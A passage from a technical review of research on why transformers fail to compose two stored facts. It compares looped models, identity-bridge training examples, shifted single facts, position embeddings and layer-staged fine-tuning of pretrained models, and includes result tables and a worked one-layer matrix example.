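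The result may not fully apply to the standard graph, where Michelle has often served as a bridge and her state works for her other facts. Applying the same intervention to the IO queries that Zhang and colleagues' looped models still get wrong would show how much of the remaining gap has the same cause. Testing it on He and colleagues' new facts would also be useful, because the bridge entity there is familiar and only the second fact is new.

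Fu and colleagues then built the change into the network and called the resulting model DiscoLoop. Between passes, it adds a decoded embedding to the hidden state at every position. This embedding is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token, so training can adjust it smoothly. DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both graphs. On an English version of the task, it answered about 95% of the queries from the second graph, while the plain looped model failed on them.

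They also tested chains of three facts, which require two bridge entities. With three passes, DiscoLoop answered roughly 65% of the three-hop queries from the second graph, while the plain looped model stayed near zero. These results are consistent with each handover between passes introducing errors, although DiscoLoop's drop in accuracy shows that adding the embedding doesn't remove all of them.

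### Why plain looping works in some studies and fails in others

Plain looped models do well in several of these experiments and very poorly in others. The poor results come from studies that split the data by entity and used few two-hop examples:

| Study | Split | Two-hop examples per composed fact | Queries with two isolated facts, plain looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | by fact | 12.6 | accuracy rises, long after II |
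| Kohli and colleagues | by fact | 7.2 | accuracy rises, long after II |
| Zhang and colleagues | by fact | 7.2 | 84%, or 60% in the appendix |
| He and colleagues | by fact | 18 | reliable after about 1 million steps |
| Fu and colleagues | by entity | 2 | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | by entity | 2 | at most 1.2% |

Both differences could affect the bridge state. The model has more opportunities to form a consistent state for an entity that often serves as a bridge. More two-hop examples also make it a greater disadvantage to treat bridge states and embeddings as separate kinds of input. The cosine similarity between the bridge state and the embedding fits this account, at 0.68 in Zhang and colleagues' looped model and about 0.3 in Fu and colleagues'. But the models also differed in size and length of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

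Zhang and Chen used the same two-graph design as Fu and colleagues but wrote the facts as short sentences. They built a family of looped models, called Baton, that turn the first pass's prediction into a token embedding and place it in a separate slot, which the second pass can read like an input token. When trained only on the final answer, two of the three versions correctly answered 98% to 100% of the questions from the second graph.

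In a further test, they kept the slot but filled it with the hidden state, rescaled to the typical size of an embedding. As they had predicted, this harmed generalization. The facts were in the same shared weights, and the second pass received the bridge entity by the same route, so the difference must come from the form of the input. This result supports Fu and colleagues' conclusion, using models trained under each condition from the start.

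Zhang and Chen also found that shared weights and a suitable bridge state aren't always enough. DiscoLoop, which had worked for Fu and colleagues, answered at most 1.2% of the second-graph questions in Zhang and Chen's sentence format. Zhang and Chen attribute this to the embedding DiscoLoop adds at the answer position. If the first pass has already found an answer, the second can copy it, so training no longer reinforces the lookup that a two-hop question needs.

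One version of Baton had a similar flaw. When it recalled a single fact, a slot contained the first pass's answer, which the second pass could copy. Accuracy on the second graph peaked at 78% to 91% and then fell to between 6% and 56%. When Zhang and Chen hid that slot, final accuracy rose in all four runs, and three ended at 88% to 95%. Learning a single fact therefore helps with the second hop only if it trains the second pass to look the fact up.

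When trained on every token, as commercial language models are, even the version of Baton that did best lost accuracy after its peak. It ended at between 14% and 86%, compared with at least 96% when trained only on answers. The decline came from the second hop, although the model could still recall both facts individually. Shared weights and an embedding for the bridge entity don't prevent the decline, and its cause is still unclear.

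### The missing comparison

Looping was meant to test storage, but it changes both which facts the second pass can access and the form in which that pass receives the bridge entity, so its success can't show how much each change contributes. The delays in He and colleagues' model and the success of Fu and colleagues' intervention make this form a likely second cause of the failure to compose, and it can persist even when the upper layers can access the facts.

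They don't show that access is unimportant. Fu and colleagues' results on the second graph cover three of the four combinations that would separate the two causes:

| | Hidden state only | Decoded embedding added |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | about 0% | not tested |
| Shared weights | 8.3% | nearly 100% |

One could fill this gap by training a DiscoLoop with separate weights for each pass. Inserting embeddings into a finished standard transformer would not be a fair test, because its upper layers never learned to use them as input. The model with separate weights should succeed on the second graph if the form of the bridge state is the only problem, but it should still fail if the upper layers also need their own copy of each fact, because they would not have learned the facts from that graph. Lin and colleagues' identity bridge could also help separate the causes, since it changes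 the form of the bridge state through additional training data and doesn't require shared weights.

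## Teaching the model that the bridge entity is the same as output and input

If the second hop fails because the bridge entity reaches it in the wrong form, better training data might fix the problem without sharing weights or inserting decoded embeddings between passes. Lin and colleagues tested this by making one small addition to the training data.

They argue that nothing in the usual data requires a model to represent Michelle the same way as an answer and as a subject. To learn (Barack, wife, Michelle), it needs a state that produces the output "Michelle". To learn (Michelle, born in, 1964), it needs a response to the input "Michelle". A network can use unrelated representations for these without increasing its training loss. Their GPT-2-style model used the same vector for a token at the input and at the output, but the layers in between can still handle the two roles differently.

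To show the problem, they trained this model on single facts only and then patched it. They ran the input (Barack, wife), recorded the hidden state at "wife" after various layers, and inserted it in place of "Michelle" in the input (Michelle, born in). If that state were equivalent to Michelle, the remaining layers should have produced 1964. The test failed completely, but like the other failed patches, this result is consistent with both explanations.

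To fix this, they add one training example for each bridge entity, with the entity as both the input and the correct output. For example, the input "Michelle" has the output "Michelle". These examples, which they call an identity bridge, add no facts about Michelle and no two-hop questions. In the simplest version of their task, transformers modeled on LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma then answered nearly all two-hop queries correctly, although they had never trained on one.

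Each entity seems to need its own identity example. When Lin and colleagues removed some of these examples or gave them wrong labels, two-hop accuracy closely followed the share left intact. The models had evidently not learned a general rule that an entity is the same whether it appears as an output or an input.

### A model with one layer

To explain the effect, Lin and colleagues analyze a much simpler model, which they call Emb–MLP. It amounts to a one-layer transformer whose attention weighs all tokens equally:

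f(X) = (E_{x₁} + E_{x₂} + … + E_{xₛ}) · P

X is a sequence of s tokens, E_x is the embedding of token x, and P is a matrix that turns the summed embeddings into a score for every possible output. Despite the "MLP" in its name, this version has no nonlinear step, so one can multiply the two matrices in advance and represent the whole model as a single matrix, W = E · P. Each row of W holds one input token's scores for all the outputs, and the scores for a query are the sum of the rows for its tokens.

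Many different tables fit the same training facts, so what matters is which one training finds. Once a model of this type fits its data, further training keeps widening the margin, the gap between the correct output's score and the best wrong one. The weights drift toward a solution that achieves a given margin with the smallest possible weights. For a product of two matrices, this leads to the following problem:

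minimize ‖W‖∗, subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

The nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix uses each of its independent patterns. The norm is lower when the rows can be built from a few shared patterns than when every row needs its own, so minimizing it favors matrices that reuse patterns.

The mathematics guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point of the original problem, not that it finds the best table. But the tables Lin and colleagues obtained by training closely matched the predicted ones.

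### Three couples

Three chains illustrate this: Barack, Michelle and 1964; George, Laura and 1946; Bill, Hillary and 1947. The training data contain (Barack, wife) → Michelle, (Michelle, born in) → 1964, the identity example Michelle → Michelle, and the same for the other two couples. Solving the minimization problem gives the scores below, rounded to two decimals. The rows for the other couples follow the same pattern.

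| Input token | Michelle | Laura, Hillary (each) | 1964 | 1946, 1947 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| Michelle | 1.28 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.72 |
| wife | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| born in | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Sum for (Barack, wife, born in)** | 0.08 | −0.92 | **1.08** | 0.33 |

The two relations only determine whether the answer is a person or a year. "Wife" raises the scores of all the people, and "born in" raises those of all the years, so everything specific to a couple has to come from the rows for Barack and Michelle.

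Training requires Michelle's row to score "Michelle" highest on its own, because of the identity example, and to score 1964 highest when combined with "born in". The row therefore scores Michelle 1.33 higher than the other two women, and 1964 higher than the other two years by 1.00. Barack's row is trained only to score Michelle highest, and no training example requires it to score 1964 above 1946. Yet it scores Michelle 1.00 higher than the other women and 1964 higher than the other years by 0.75, which is three-quarters of each margin in Michelle's row.

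This happens because a scaled copy of a pattern already in the table adds less to the nuclear norm than a new pattern that points to Michelle alone. The matrix above has a nuclear norm of 7.25, while the lowest-norm alternative in which Barack's row favors none of the three years has a norm of 7.73. Training should therefore lead to the matrix above, and the two-hop query then produces 1964 with a margin of 0.75.

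Without the identity examples, the solution changes:

| Input token | Michelle | Laura, Hillary (each) | 1964 | 1946, 1947 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 0.71 | −0.29 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Michelle | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.71 | −0.29 |
| wife | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| born in | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| **Sum for (Barack, wife, born in)** | **0.71** | −0.29 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Michelle's row no longer needs to favor "Michelle", so no pattern in the table connects the output "Michelle" with the output 1964. Copying Michelle's row would therefore not help Barack's row produce the right answers. Barack's row now favors no year over another, and the contributions of "wife" and "born in" cancel out, so the model answers "Michelle". The correct answer falls short by 0.75.

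Lin and colleagues prove both results for the general case with one relation per hop, the first of them for a sufficiently large number of chains. With identity examples, the margin is positive on every two-hop query, and without them it is negative on every one. (The published proof of the negative result leaves out the condition that Michelle must also outscore other people's birth years. The second table includes it, and the conclusion is the same.)

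### Failure without layers

This model has no lower and upper layers. It keeps every fact in one table and uses the whole table for every query. It still fails to combine facts without the identity examples and succeeds with them, so where the facts are stored cannot be the cause here.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) independently reached the same result in a different way. *Feature Resemblance* treats two-hop reasoning as a kind of analogy. If a model learns that a pika and a finch both have feathers, and that the pika is a bird, it may conclude that the finch is a bird too (the example is the paper's; real pikas are mammals). Similarly, a training example that maps Michelle to herself gives Barack and Michelle something in common, since both now lead to the answer "Michelle". The model can then transfer Michelle's birth year to Barack.

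Xu and colleagues also study a single-block model, but theirs learns how much attention to give each token. They prove that, under conditions such as a very large embedding dimension and small initial weights, training with identity examples gives Barack and Michelle nearly parallel internal vectors and reduces the error on the test queries to zero. Without identity examples, the vectors stay almost perpendicular, and the model never does better than guessing. These theorems cover a finite number of training steps, whereas Lin and colleagues describe where training ends up in the long run. However, the theorems assume that the attention layer trains before the output layer.

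Their experiments used ordinary training for GPT-2 and gave the same contrast:

| Model | Identity examples | Cosine similarity of subject and bridge | Accuracy on test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | yes | 0.91 | 100% |
| One layer | no | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | yes | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.02 | 0% |

The order of training may also matter. In the analogy task, GPT-2 succeeded every time when it first learned that two entities were alike and then learned a new fact about one of them. When it learned the similarity last, it succeeded 0.7% of the time. If two-hop reasoning works the same way, identity examples would do little to help the model compose facts it has already learned.

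### A direct link from subject to answer

The one-layer results are weaker evidence against the storage explanation than they first appear, because the model has learned a direct association between Barack and 1964 rather than computing Michelle and then looking up her birth year. Lin and colleagues themselves call this "clearly a form of shortcut pattern".

The first table shows this if we leave "wife" out of the input. For (Barack, born in), the scores are 1.40 for 1964, 0.65 for each of the other years, and below zero for every name. The model would therefore answer 1964, Michelle's birth year, although Barack was born in 1961. Nothing in the training data corrects this error, because subjects, bridges and answers come from separate sets and a subject never appears with the second relation.

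Xu and colleagues test this kind of input. Their "two-hop query" contains the subject and the second relation but not the first. Their 99.7% for GPT-2 therefore measures how strongly the shortcut has formed, and a model that correctly distinguished Barack's birth year from Michelle's would fail the test.

The one-layer model is not quite an example of the mismatch explanation either, since it has no hidden state for Michelle and no second lookup. The theorems show more generally that training can leave two facts unconnected even when they are stored together in the same weights, and that a little extra data can connect them.

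In the simplest task, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-2's scores for single tokens, single facts and two-hop queries have the same structure as the tables above, although deeper models could in principle make better use of the identity examples. If GPT-2 uses the direct link too, its success is little evidence about storage, because a model can go straight from Barack to 1964 without storing Michelle's birth year in its upper layers.

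The data also make the storage problem easier to avoid. In the standard graph, many facts are used in both hops, so the model must store them twice. Here, subjects and bridges are separate sets of entities, so each fact is used in only one hop. A model that did perform both lookups could store facts about subjects in its lower layers and facts about bridges in its upper layers, without duplicating any.

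Lin and colleagues looked for the same link in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned several on single facts from a collection of real two-hop questions, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, like "the novel was born in the city of". On these prompts too, the probability of the correct city rose for questions the models had learned to answer, but only slightly for questions they still got wrong.

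They take this as evidence that pretrained models rely on the shortcut. But most people would also read "the novel was born in" as a garbled question about the author. A model that filled in the author and then looked up the birthplace would produce the same result, so the test doesn't distinguish a direct link from two proper steps.

Identity examples made no significant difference to the pretrained models' accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides equivalent examples, since text is full of repeated names, and saved copies of OLMo, an openly released language model, could reliably repeat the bridge entities when asked to. If so, the case for the identity bridge as a general remedy is weaker, because pretrained models still often fail on two-hop questions. But repeating a name from the prompt, which a model can do by copying, may be a different ability from using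 a name it has just inferred as though that name had been in the prompt.

### More relations

The direct link works in the simplest task because each subject has only one possible two-hop answer. Lin and colleagues measure task complexity by C, the number of first-hop relations. With C = 1, Barack's only relative is his wife. With C = 9, he has nine relatives, and the model has to use the first relation to choose whose birth year to give. Birth year is still the only second-hop relation.

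They trained each model at complexities from C = 1 to C = 9. In the three recent designs, two-hop accuracy started at nearly 100% and declined steadily as they added relations. The accuracies of standard GPT-2 and the one-layer model fell together.

For the one-layer model, a decline is unavoidable, because adding up rows cannot express every set of answers. Suppose that Barack's wife and Craig's sister were born in year x, and Barack's sister and Craig's wife in year y. Write B, K, w and s for the rows of Barack, Craig, "wife" and "sister". "Born in" always adds the same amount to each year, so it can be included in w and s. The four queries then require:

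- Barack's wife: Bₓ + wₓ > B_y + w_y
- Barack's sister: B_y + s_y > Bₓ + sₓ
- Craig's wife: K_y + w_y > Kₓ + wₓ
- Craig's sister: Kₓ + sₓ > K_y + s_y

Adding the first two lines gives wₓ + s_y > w_y + sₓ, and adding the last two gives the opposite, so no choice of scores satisfies all four. The model can learn that both years are related to Barack, but not which of them belongs to his wife.

GPT-2 has nonlinear layers, so this limit does not apply to it, yet its accuracy fell in the same way. Lin and colleagues conclude from this that the one-layer model is a good stand-in for GPT-2. The evidence is indirect, since two models can get worse together for different reasons, but it fits the two models' similar scores at C = 1.

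Accuracy held up better when GPT-2 started from smaller initial weights or was trained with weight decay. In these models, the hidden state for (Barack, wife) lay closer to the state for Michelle than in the standard model. In one such model with C = 2, the direct link between subjects and answers formed first during training, while accuracy on two-hop queries was still low. Accuracy then improved as the two kinds of state moved closer together.

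This part of the work best supports the mismatch explanation for deeper networks. At C = 2 the direct link is no longer sufficient, and success seems to depend on whether the state for Barack's wife resembles the one for Michelle. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because Lin and colleagues judged the resemblance from two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, which can distort distances, and did not intervene on the states to check that the resemblance caused the improvement. Smaller weights could also help in other ways. Even if the explanation is correct, it applies to a task in which no fact has to serve in both hops.

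Longer chains are also a problem. A one-layer model trained on chains of three facts, with identity examples for both bridge entities, learned the links across one and two hops but not the link from the first entity to the last. It learned that link only when the training data also included two-hop examples. An association apparently does not carry across a second bridge entity without additional examples.

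Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge on a harder graph, where it had no effect. In their small graph, every entity has one fact for every relation. They trained an eight-layer model on the single facts and identity examples, with no two-hop examples. The model fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on two-hop queries stayed at zero for both composed and isolated facts.

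They describe this as a conceptual adaptation of Lin and colleagues' method, not an exact replication. One difference is that they use 20 relations at each hop, while Lin and colleagues used at most nine at the first hop and one at the second. They see their result as consistent with the decline that Lin and colleagues reported.

The way the graph reuses entities may matter even more. The same entities serve as subjects, bridges and answers, and the graph always includes a fact for (Barack, born in). A direct link from Barack to Michelle's birth year would make the model get Barack's own birth year wrong, so training would remove it, which rules out the shortcut. Any fact can also be either the first or the second hop of a query, which brings back the storage problem. One cannot tell from a score of zero which of these effects was decisive. Without two-hop examples, the model may never have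 learned that a query with two relations calls for two lookups.

Neither group reports the effect of adding identity examples to the standard training data, which includes two-hop examples. That would be a much more direct test of the two explanations. The two-hop examples already let the model retrieve Michelle's other facts from her state, and the identity example would link her role as an output to her role as an input. If the mismatch is the whole problem, the model should then be able to answer (Barack, wife, home town). The storage explanation predicts that it would still fail, because an example that maps Michelle to Michelle doesn't store anything about Chicago in the upper layers.

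If this training succeeded, the cause would still need checking. To output "Michelle" at the position of her own name, the model has to keep her identity there through the last layer. When it trains on (Michelle, home town, Chicago), the upper layers could then read her name from that position and learn the fact themselves, which would accidentally give them the copy they lacked. Zhang and colleagues' attention masking could detect this. If blocking the upper layers' access to "Michelle" began to hurt the recall of single facts, the lookup would have moved to those layers.

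## Showing isolated facts in the second-hop position

Besides the identity bridge, Venuto and Venuto tried another change to the training data, in which they repeated the single facts one position later in the input, where the second hop takes place. On a small graph, this was enough to raise the accuracy of a standard transformer, with separate weights in every layer, from almost zero to 100% on OO queries.

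### Moving a fact by one token

A single fact normally has the form (b, r₂, t), so the relation is the second token. In a two-hop query, (h, r₁, r₂, t), the same relation is the third token. Venuto and Venuto put a placeholder token, m, in front of the fact, which gives (m, b, r₂, t):

| Input | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Michelle | home town | | Chicago |
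| Shifted fact | m | Michelle | home town | Chicago |
| Two-hop query | Barack | wife | home town | Chicago |

"Home town" now has the same position as in the two-hop query, and Michelle's own token moves to the position where the model forms a hidden state for her in that query. Venuto and Venuto added shifted versions of both composed and isolated facts, but no two-hop examples that use isolated facts, so nothing in the training data connects Barack with Chicago.

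Their main graph has 200 entities and 20 relations. Each entity has one fact for every relation, which makes 4,000 facts, about 200 of them isolated. There are 12.6 two-hop examples per composed fact, enough to cover roughly two-thirds of the possible II chains. The network is the usual eight-layer GPT-2-style model.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper half of their model on embeddings, the second hop began to work but the first mostly stopped, so few OO queries succeeded. The shifted facts, by contrast, evidently fix the second hop without damaging the first. The test is small, though, because the graph contains only about 200 OO chains by a rough estimate. It should also contain about 3,800 IO chains, which would test the second hop on its own, but Venuto and Venuto did not use them.

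Venuto and Venuto also trained on the standard graph, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, for the same number of steps. OO accuracy began to rise much later and had not reached its maximum when training ended. They attribute the delay to this graph's lower density, since each entity has facts for only a tenth of the relations.

A simpler explanation is that the model had too little training. In both graphs, each entity has 20 facts and each relation appears in about 200, but the standard graph has ten times as many facts in total. If the ratio and batch size were the same, an equal number of steps gave only a tenth as many passes through the data. Wang and colleagues found that the number of passes needed for II queries hardly depends on the size of the graph. If that also holds here, training on the standard graph would take about ten times as many steps, which fits Venuto and Venuto's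 expectation that the model would eventually catch up.

### Why the composed facts have to move too

Venuto and Venuto then took away parts of the training data:

| Shifted composed facts | Shifted isolated facts | Two-hop examples | OO queries, small graph | OO queries, standard graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | yes | full accuracy | late, incomplete rise |
| none | all | yes | failure | failure |
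| all | some | yes | partial success | failure |
| all | all | no | failure, on II queries too | not run |

In the second row, the model was trained on (m, Michelle, home town, Chicago), with every token in the right position, but still couldn't use the fact as a second hop. Training in the right position is therefore not enough. Venuto and Venuto conclude that the shifted composed facts act as a "knowledge bridge" between the isolated facts and the two-hop examples.

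This bridge probably works through the same kind of overlap that lets a model learn to chain facts from two-hop examples alone. For the model, (m, Michelle) is much like another first hop that leads to Michelle. When the composed facts are shifted too, (m, Michelle) and (Barack, wife) lead to the same answers when followed by any of about a dozen relations, which favors a shared hidden state. Once the two pairs share a hidden state, learning that (m, Michelle, home town) leads to Chicago also teaches the model the answer for (Barack, wife, home town).

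If only isolated facts are shifted, this overlap disappears. In the training data, an average of just one relation then follows (m, Michelle), and no two-hop example uses the shifted fact as its second hop. Training therefore doesn't push the model to treat (m, Michelle) like (Barack, wife). The model can learn the shifted facts as a separate list of about 200 items that all begin with the same token.

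On this reading, the result is also consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that second-hop success depends on matching queries appearing in training. A shifted fact is in effect such a query, with a trivial first hop. Venuto and Venuto added no compositional examples with isolated facts, as they say, but they did train the model on the second half of every test query.

The last row of the table shows that a model doesn't learn to chain facts from position alone. This failure is weak evidence about where the model stores isolated facts, because it affects composed facts just as much.

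### Some facts shifted, others not

The partial success in the third row could help show whether the model stores second-hop facts one by one. If it does, OO accuracy should level off near the share of isolated facts that Venuto and Venuto shifted, and nearly all correct answers should come from queries that use one of those facts as the second hop.

They don't report that share or which queries the model answered correctly. The result is therefore compatible with fact-by-fact storage but isn't evidence for it.

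The failure on the standard graph is harder to explain this way. If every fact had its own entry, shifting half of them should give about half the accuracy of shifting all of them at the same point in training, not zero. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the lower density makes the missing facts more damaging, or that success is only delayed. A delay seems quite possible, since even the run with all the facts shifted was unfinished, but it would mean that the isolated facts help one another to some extent. They might do so by drawing the hidden states for (m, Michelle) and (Barack, wife) together, which could help the model with all facts about Michelle.

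### Where the model looks up the shifted facts

Venuto and Venuto designed their data with Wang and colleagues' circuit in mind, but they did not examine the layers of the trained model. If the model still works in two steps, its upper layers must be able to retrieve Chicago from Michelle. But the accuracy curves don't show whether the shifted facts put this link into the upper layers, or it was already there and the model learned to treat the bridge state like a subject token.

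Wang and colleagues' method of counting stored facts doesn't clearly predict the outcome either. In the small graph, the lower layers have to store all 4,000 facts, and the upper layers need up to 3,800 for the second hop. The lower layers could answer every shifted fact from what they already store. Looking up the isolated ones in the upper layers would take about 200 more entries, so using the lower layers would, if anything, require slightly less storage. The shared hidden state described above is a more likely reason for the upper layers to learn the isolated facts.

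Zhang and colleagues' attention masking could help distinguish the mismatch and storage explanations, particularly in the model trained with only the isolated facts shifted. The experiment would stop "home town" from attending to "Michelle" in the shifted fact, first in the lower layers and then in layers 6–8. If only the upper layers mattered, the model would be looking up the fact there and still failing on OO queries. That would strongly support the mismatch explanation. If only the lower layers mattered, the storage explanation would become more likely.

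In the successful model, patching would show whether the two kinds of state are interchangeable. A researcher could take the middle-layer state for Michelle from (m, Michelle, born in) and insert it into a query about the home town of Bill's wife. If the answer changed to Chicago, the upper layers would be processing an entity given as a token the same way as one retrieved by a first hop.

### Token position as a separate cause

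The experiment raises the possibility that isolated facts fail as second hops because of their position in the input, not the layer in which the model needs them. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each token's absolute position to that token's embedding, so "home town" in second position is a different input from "home town" in third position. A model that learned Michelle's home town only with the phrase in second position might not retrieve it when the phrase is in third.

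A dependence on position would produce the same pattern of failures. In an OI query, the isolated fact occupies the same two positions as in single-fact training, and the model eventually succeeds. In an IO query, the isolated fact comes one position later, and the model fails. Training that never uses a composed fact as the second hop also never places it in that later position. So the behavioral tests that separate the two hops do not show whether the failures come from the layer where a fact is stored or the position where it appears.

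Zhang and colleagues' main repair doesn't separate them either, because it used hidden states from the r₁ and r₂ positions, which may encode position as well as the entity and relation.

Their experiment with embeddings is better evidence, because IO accuracy reached nearly 100% even though the isolated facts never appeared in the third position. Kohli and colleagues' looped models are also evidence against a purely positional cause. Their two-hop experiments used absolute position embeddings, and the looped models learned to answer OO queries without being trained on isolated facts in a later position. In Venuto and Venuto's experiment, shifting only the isolated facts was not enough, though it should have been if position were the only obstacle.

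Position may still contribute to the failure. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied a related task in which small transformers apply a series of functions, such as sorting or removing consonants, to a string of letters in the prompt. They varied how much the functions at each position differed between training and testing, which they measured as

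D_pos = (1/k) · Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

where k is the number of functions in the series, Tⱼ is the function in position j, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As this difference grew, the models did worse on new combinations. This happened even to models that wrote out every intermediate string. Such models can start each step afresh from the written text, so a missing copy of a function in the upper layers is a less likely cause. However, the functions' neighbors also matter in this task, and a function applied to a visible string is not the same as a stored fact about an inferred person.

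A direct test would be to train the standard model with rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. In both a single fact and a second hop, the relation comes one place after the position that represents its subject. If absolute position were the main cause, the model with rotary embeddings should do much better on IO queries.

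Zhang and Chen come closest to this test. They trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer with both kinds of embedding, using their entity split. Accuracy on questions with held-out bridges was zero throughout, but the models also did poorly on new questions with familiar bridges:

| Training data and loss | Two-hop examples per composed fact | Familiar bridges, absolute | Familiar bridges, rotary | Held-out bridges, either |
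|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, answer only | 2 | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Short sentences, answer only | 2 | 9% | 6% | 0% |
| Short sentences, every token | 2 | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Short sentences, every token | 4 | 30% | 30% | 0% |

If a model can barely compose familiar facts, testing it can't show whether position stops it from composing the others. The same network reached 74% on familiar bridges when trained with four two-hop examples per composed fact and a loss on the answer only. That condition would have made a much better comparison, but Zhang and Chen ran it only with absolute positions.

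The choice of position embedding made a large difference in their looped model. On the symbolic data, the model answered 78% of new questions with familiar bridges with absolute positions, but only 13% with rotary ones. With rotary positions, it answered its two-hop training examples in the first pass, apparently from memory, and so had little need to learn the second hop.

Karmim and colleagues used rotary embeddings in all of their models and varied the order of the facts within each biography, so no fact had a fixed position. Their models still failed on two-hop questions about held-out people. One model based on Llama, pretrained on two-hop triples that left out the friend's name, correctly answered 77% of two-hop questions about exposed people but only 1% of those about held-out people. It recalled 99% of the single facts about the held-out people, so forgetting can't explain the difference.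 Absolute position can't be the whole cause of the failure, but because the data were split by entity, the results don't show which hop failed.

Kohli and colleagues dropped position embeddings in their experiments on longer chains of composed facts because early trials suggested that this helped, but those experiments did not test isolated facts. None of these studies compares position encodings on IO queries in a standard transformer that answers II queries accurately. One could also keep the absolute embeddings and number the tokens of each single fact from 2 instead of 1, with no placeholder. That would change the position without adding a token that the model can treat as part of a first hop.

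### Whether the architecture is the obstacle

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the standard transformer's design, which they say "forbids memory sharing across different layers". They conclude that transformers need some way to share memory between layers to generalize better. Zhang and colleagues similarly call the weakness of the upper layers a "fundamental architectural limitation". Venuto and Venuto disagree because they closed the gap without changing the architecture.

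Venuto and Venuto refute the strongest version of the claim, that a standard transformer cannot compose facts unless its training chains include them. They show that ordinary training on whole token sequences can find a solution, at least on a small graph. Zhang and colleagues' repair had already shown that the upper layers have room for the missing facts, but it required direct access to hidden states.

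A weaker version of the claim still holds. A network with separate weights for each layer has no built-in way to use a fact from its lower layers in its upper ones, so it may need additional training on that fact. Venuto and Venuto provided this training for the isolated facts, and accuracy fell when they provided it for only some of them. Their work shows that the training can use restated single facts in place of two-hop examples.

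In Venuto and Venuto's small graph, the shifted facts add only 4,000 examples to about 52,000. Longer chains might require more. To serve as the third hop, a fact would presumably need two placeholders in front of it, and a fact that could appear anywhere in a chain of k hops would need k versions. Venuto and Venuto tested only two hops. It's also unclear what the equivalent of a shifted fact would be in ordinary text, since Karmim and colleagues' biographies already state facts in many positions and their models still fail on held-out people.

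## Layer-targeted tests in pretrained language models

A small transformer trained from scratch contains only the facts that researchers gave it, but a pretrained language model already contains many facts about Tokyo or Japan before it learns a new one. It may also store the new fact in many layers at once. If the storage explanation also holds for pretrained models, whether a new fact works as a second hop should depend on which layers learn it. Several groups have tested this on open models released from 2021 to 2025, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. These models are far less capable than today's leading systems.

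### Forcing two new facts into the right order

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model, on invented facts in English. Each of their 693 chains links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained the model on 30 paraphrases of each fact in every chain, and on two-hop questions for 450 of the chains. They used the other 243 chains for testing.

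After ordinary fine-tuning, the model recalled the single facts and could usually answer the test questions if it wrote out the spouse's name first. Its direct answers were no better than chance. To find out whether the facts were simply in the wrong layers, Balesni and colleagues trained another copy in stages:

1. Layers 0–12 learned the first-hop facts, with all other layers frozen.
2. Layers 12–24 learned the second-hop facts, again with the rest frozen.
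3. All layers learned the two-hop questions.

They went through the stages twice to limit forgetting. One control used the original single-stage training. Another used the same stages but left every layer trainable, to show how much harm staging did alone. Staging made the model worse at single facts and at step-by-step answers, though the model could still do both to some extent. With the facts forced into the right order, direct answers stayed at chance, and the loss on the test questions fell only slightly.

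Storing a copy of the second fact in layers above the first is therefore not enough. If a missing copy had been the only obstacle, the model should have answered at least some of the questions. The third stage updated all the layers, so it could have disturbed this arrangement, but only a very thorough disruption would explain a complete failure.

The mismatch explanation fits this result better. Layers 12–24 learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained the word "Hay", whereas Zhang and colleagues repaired their small model by training its upper layers on hidden states from two-hop queries. Hay had also never been a bridge in training, like the held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' biographies. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a hidden state suited to outputting "Hay" is a poor input for the next lookup.

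They tried to correct this by adding a second training loss at layer 10. One version rewarded the model when the logit lens could decode the spouse's name from the hidden state, and another pulled the state toward the name's embedding. Neither helped, but this is a weak test of the mismatch explanation, because the model learned to produce the desired states for the training questions but not for the test chains.

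The training mix may also have contained too few two-hop examples. The 450 chains used in two-hop training contain 900 facts, which gives 0.5 two-hop examples per composed fact, compared with at least 3.6 in the 2024 experiment on small transformers. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may be too low to push the model to learn two-hop reasoning. But the ratio can't fully explain the failure, because the same model composed some pairs of facts without any two-hop fine-tuning when one fact in the pair came from pretraining.

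### When one fact comes from pretraining

In that experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught the model only first-hop facts, which linked invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, such as who created her favorite programming language or when it was released. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts it needed from pretraining, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly.

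Both explanations can account for this. On the storage explanation, pretraining has already put facts about Scala into the upper layers, and the new fact is needed only as a first hop, as in an OI query. On the mismatch explanation, Scala has appeared so often as both an answer and a subject that its two forms are already similar, perhaps through the identity mapping that Lin and colleagues think pretraining provides. Without further assumptions, neither explains why the model still failed on most questions whose second fact it knew.

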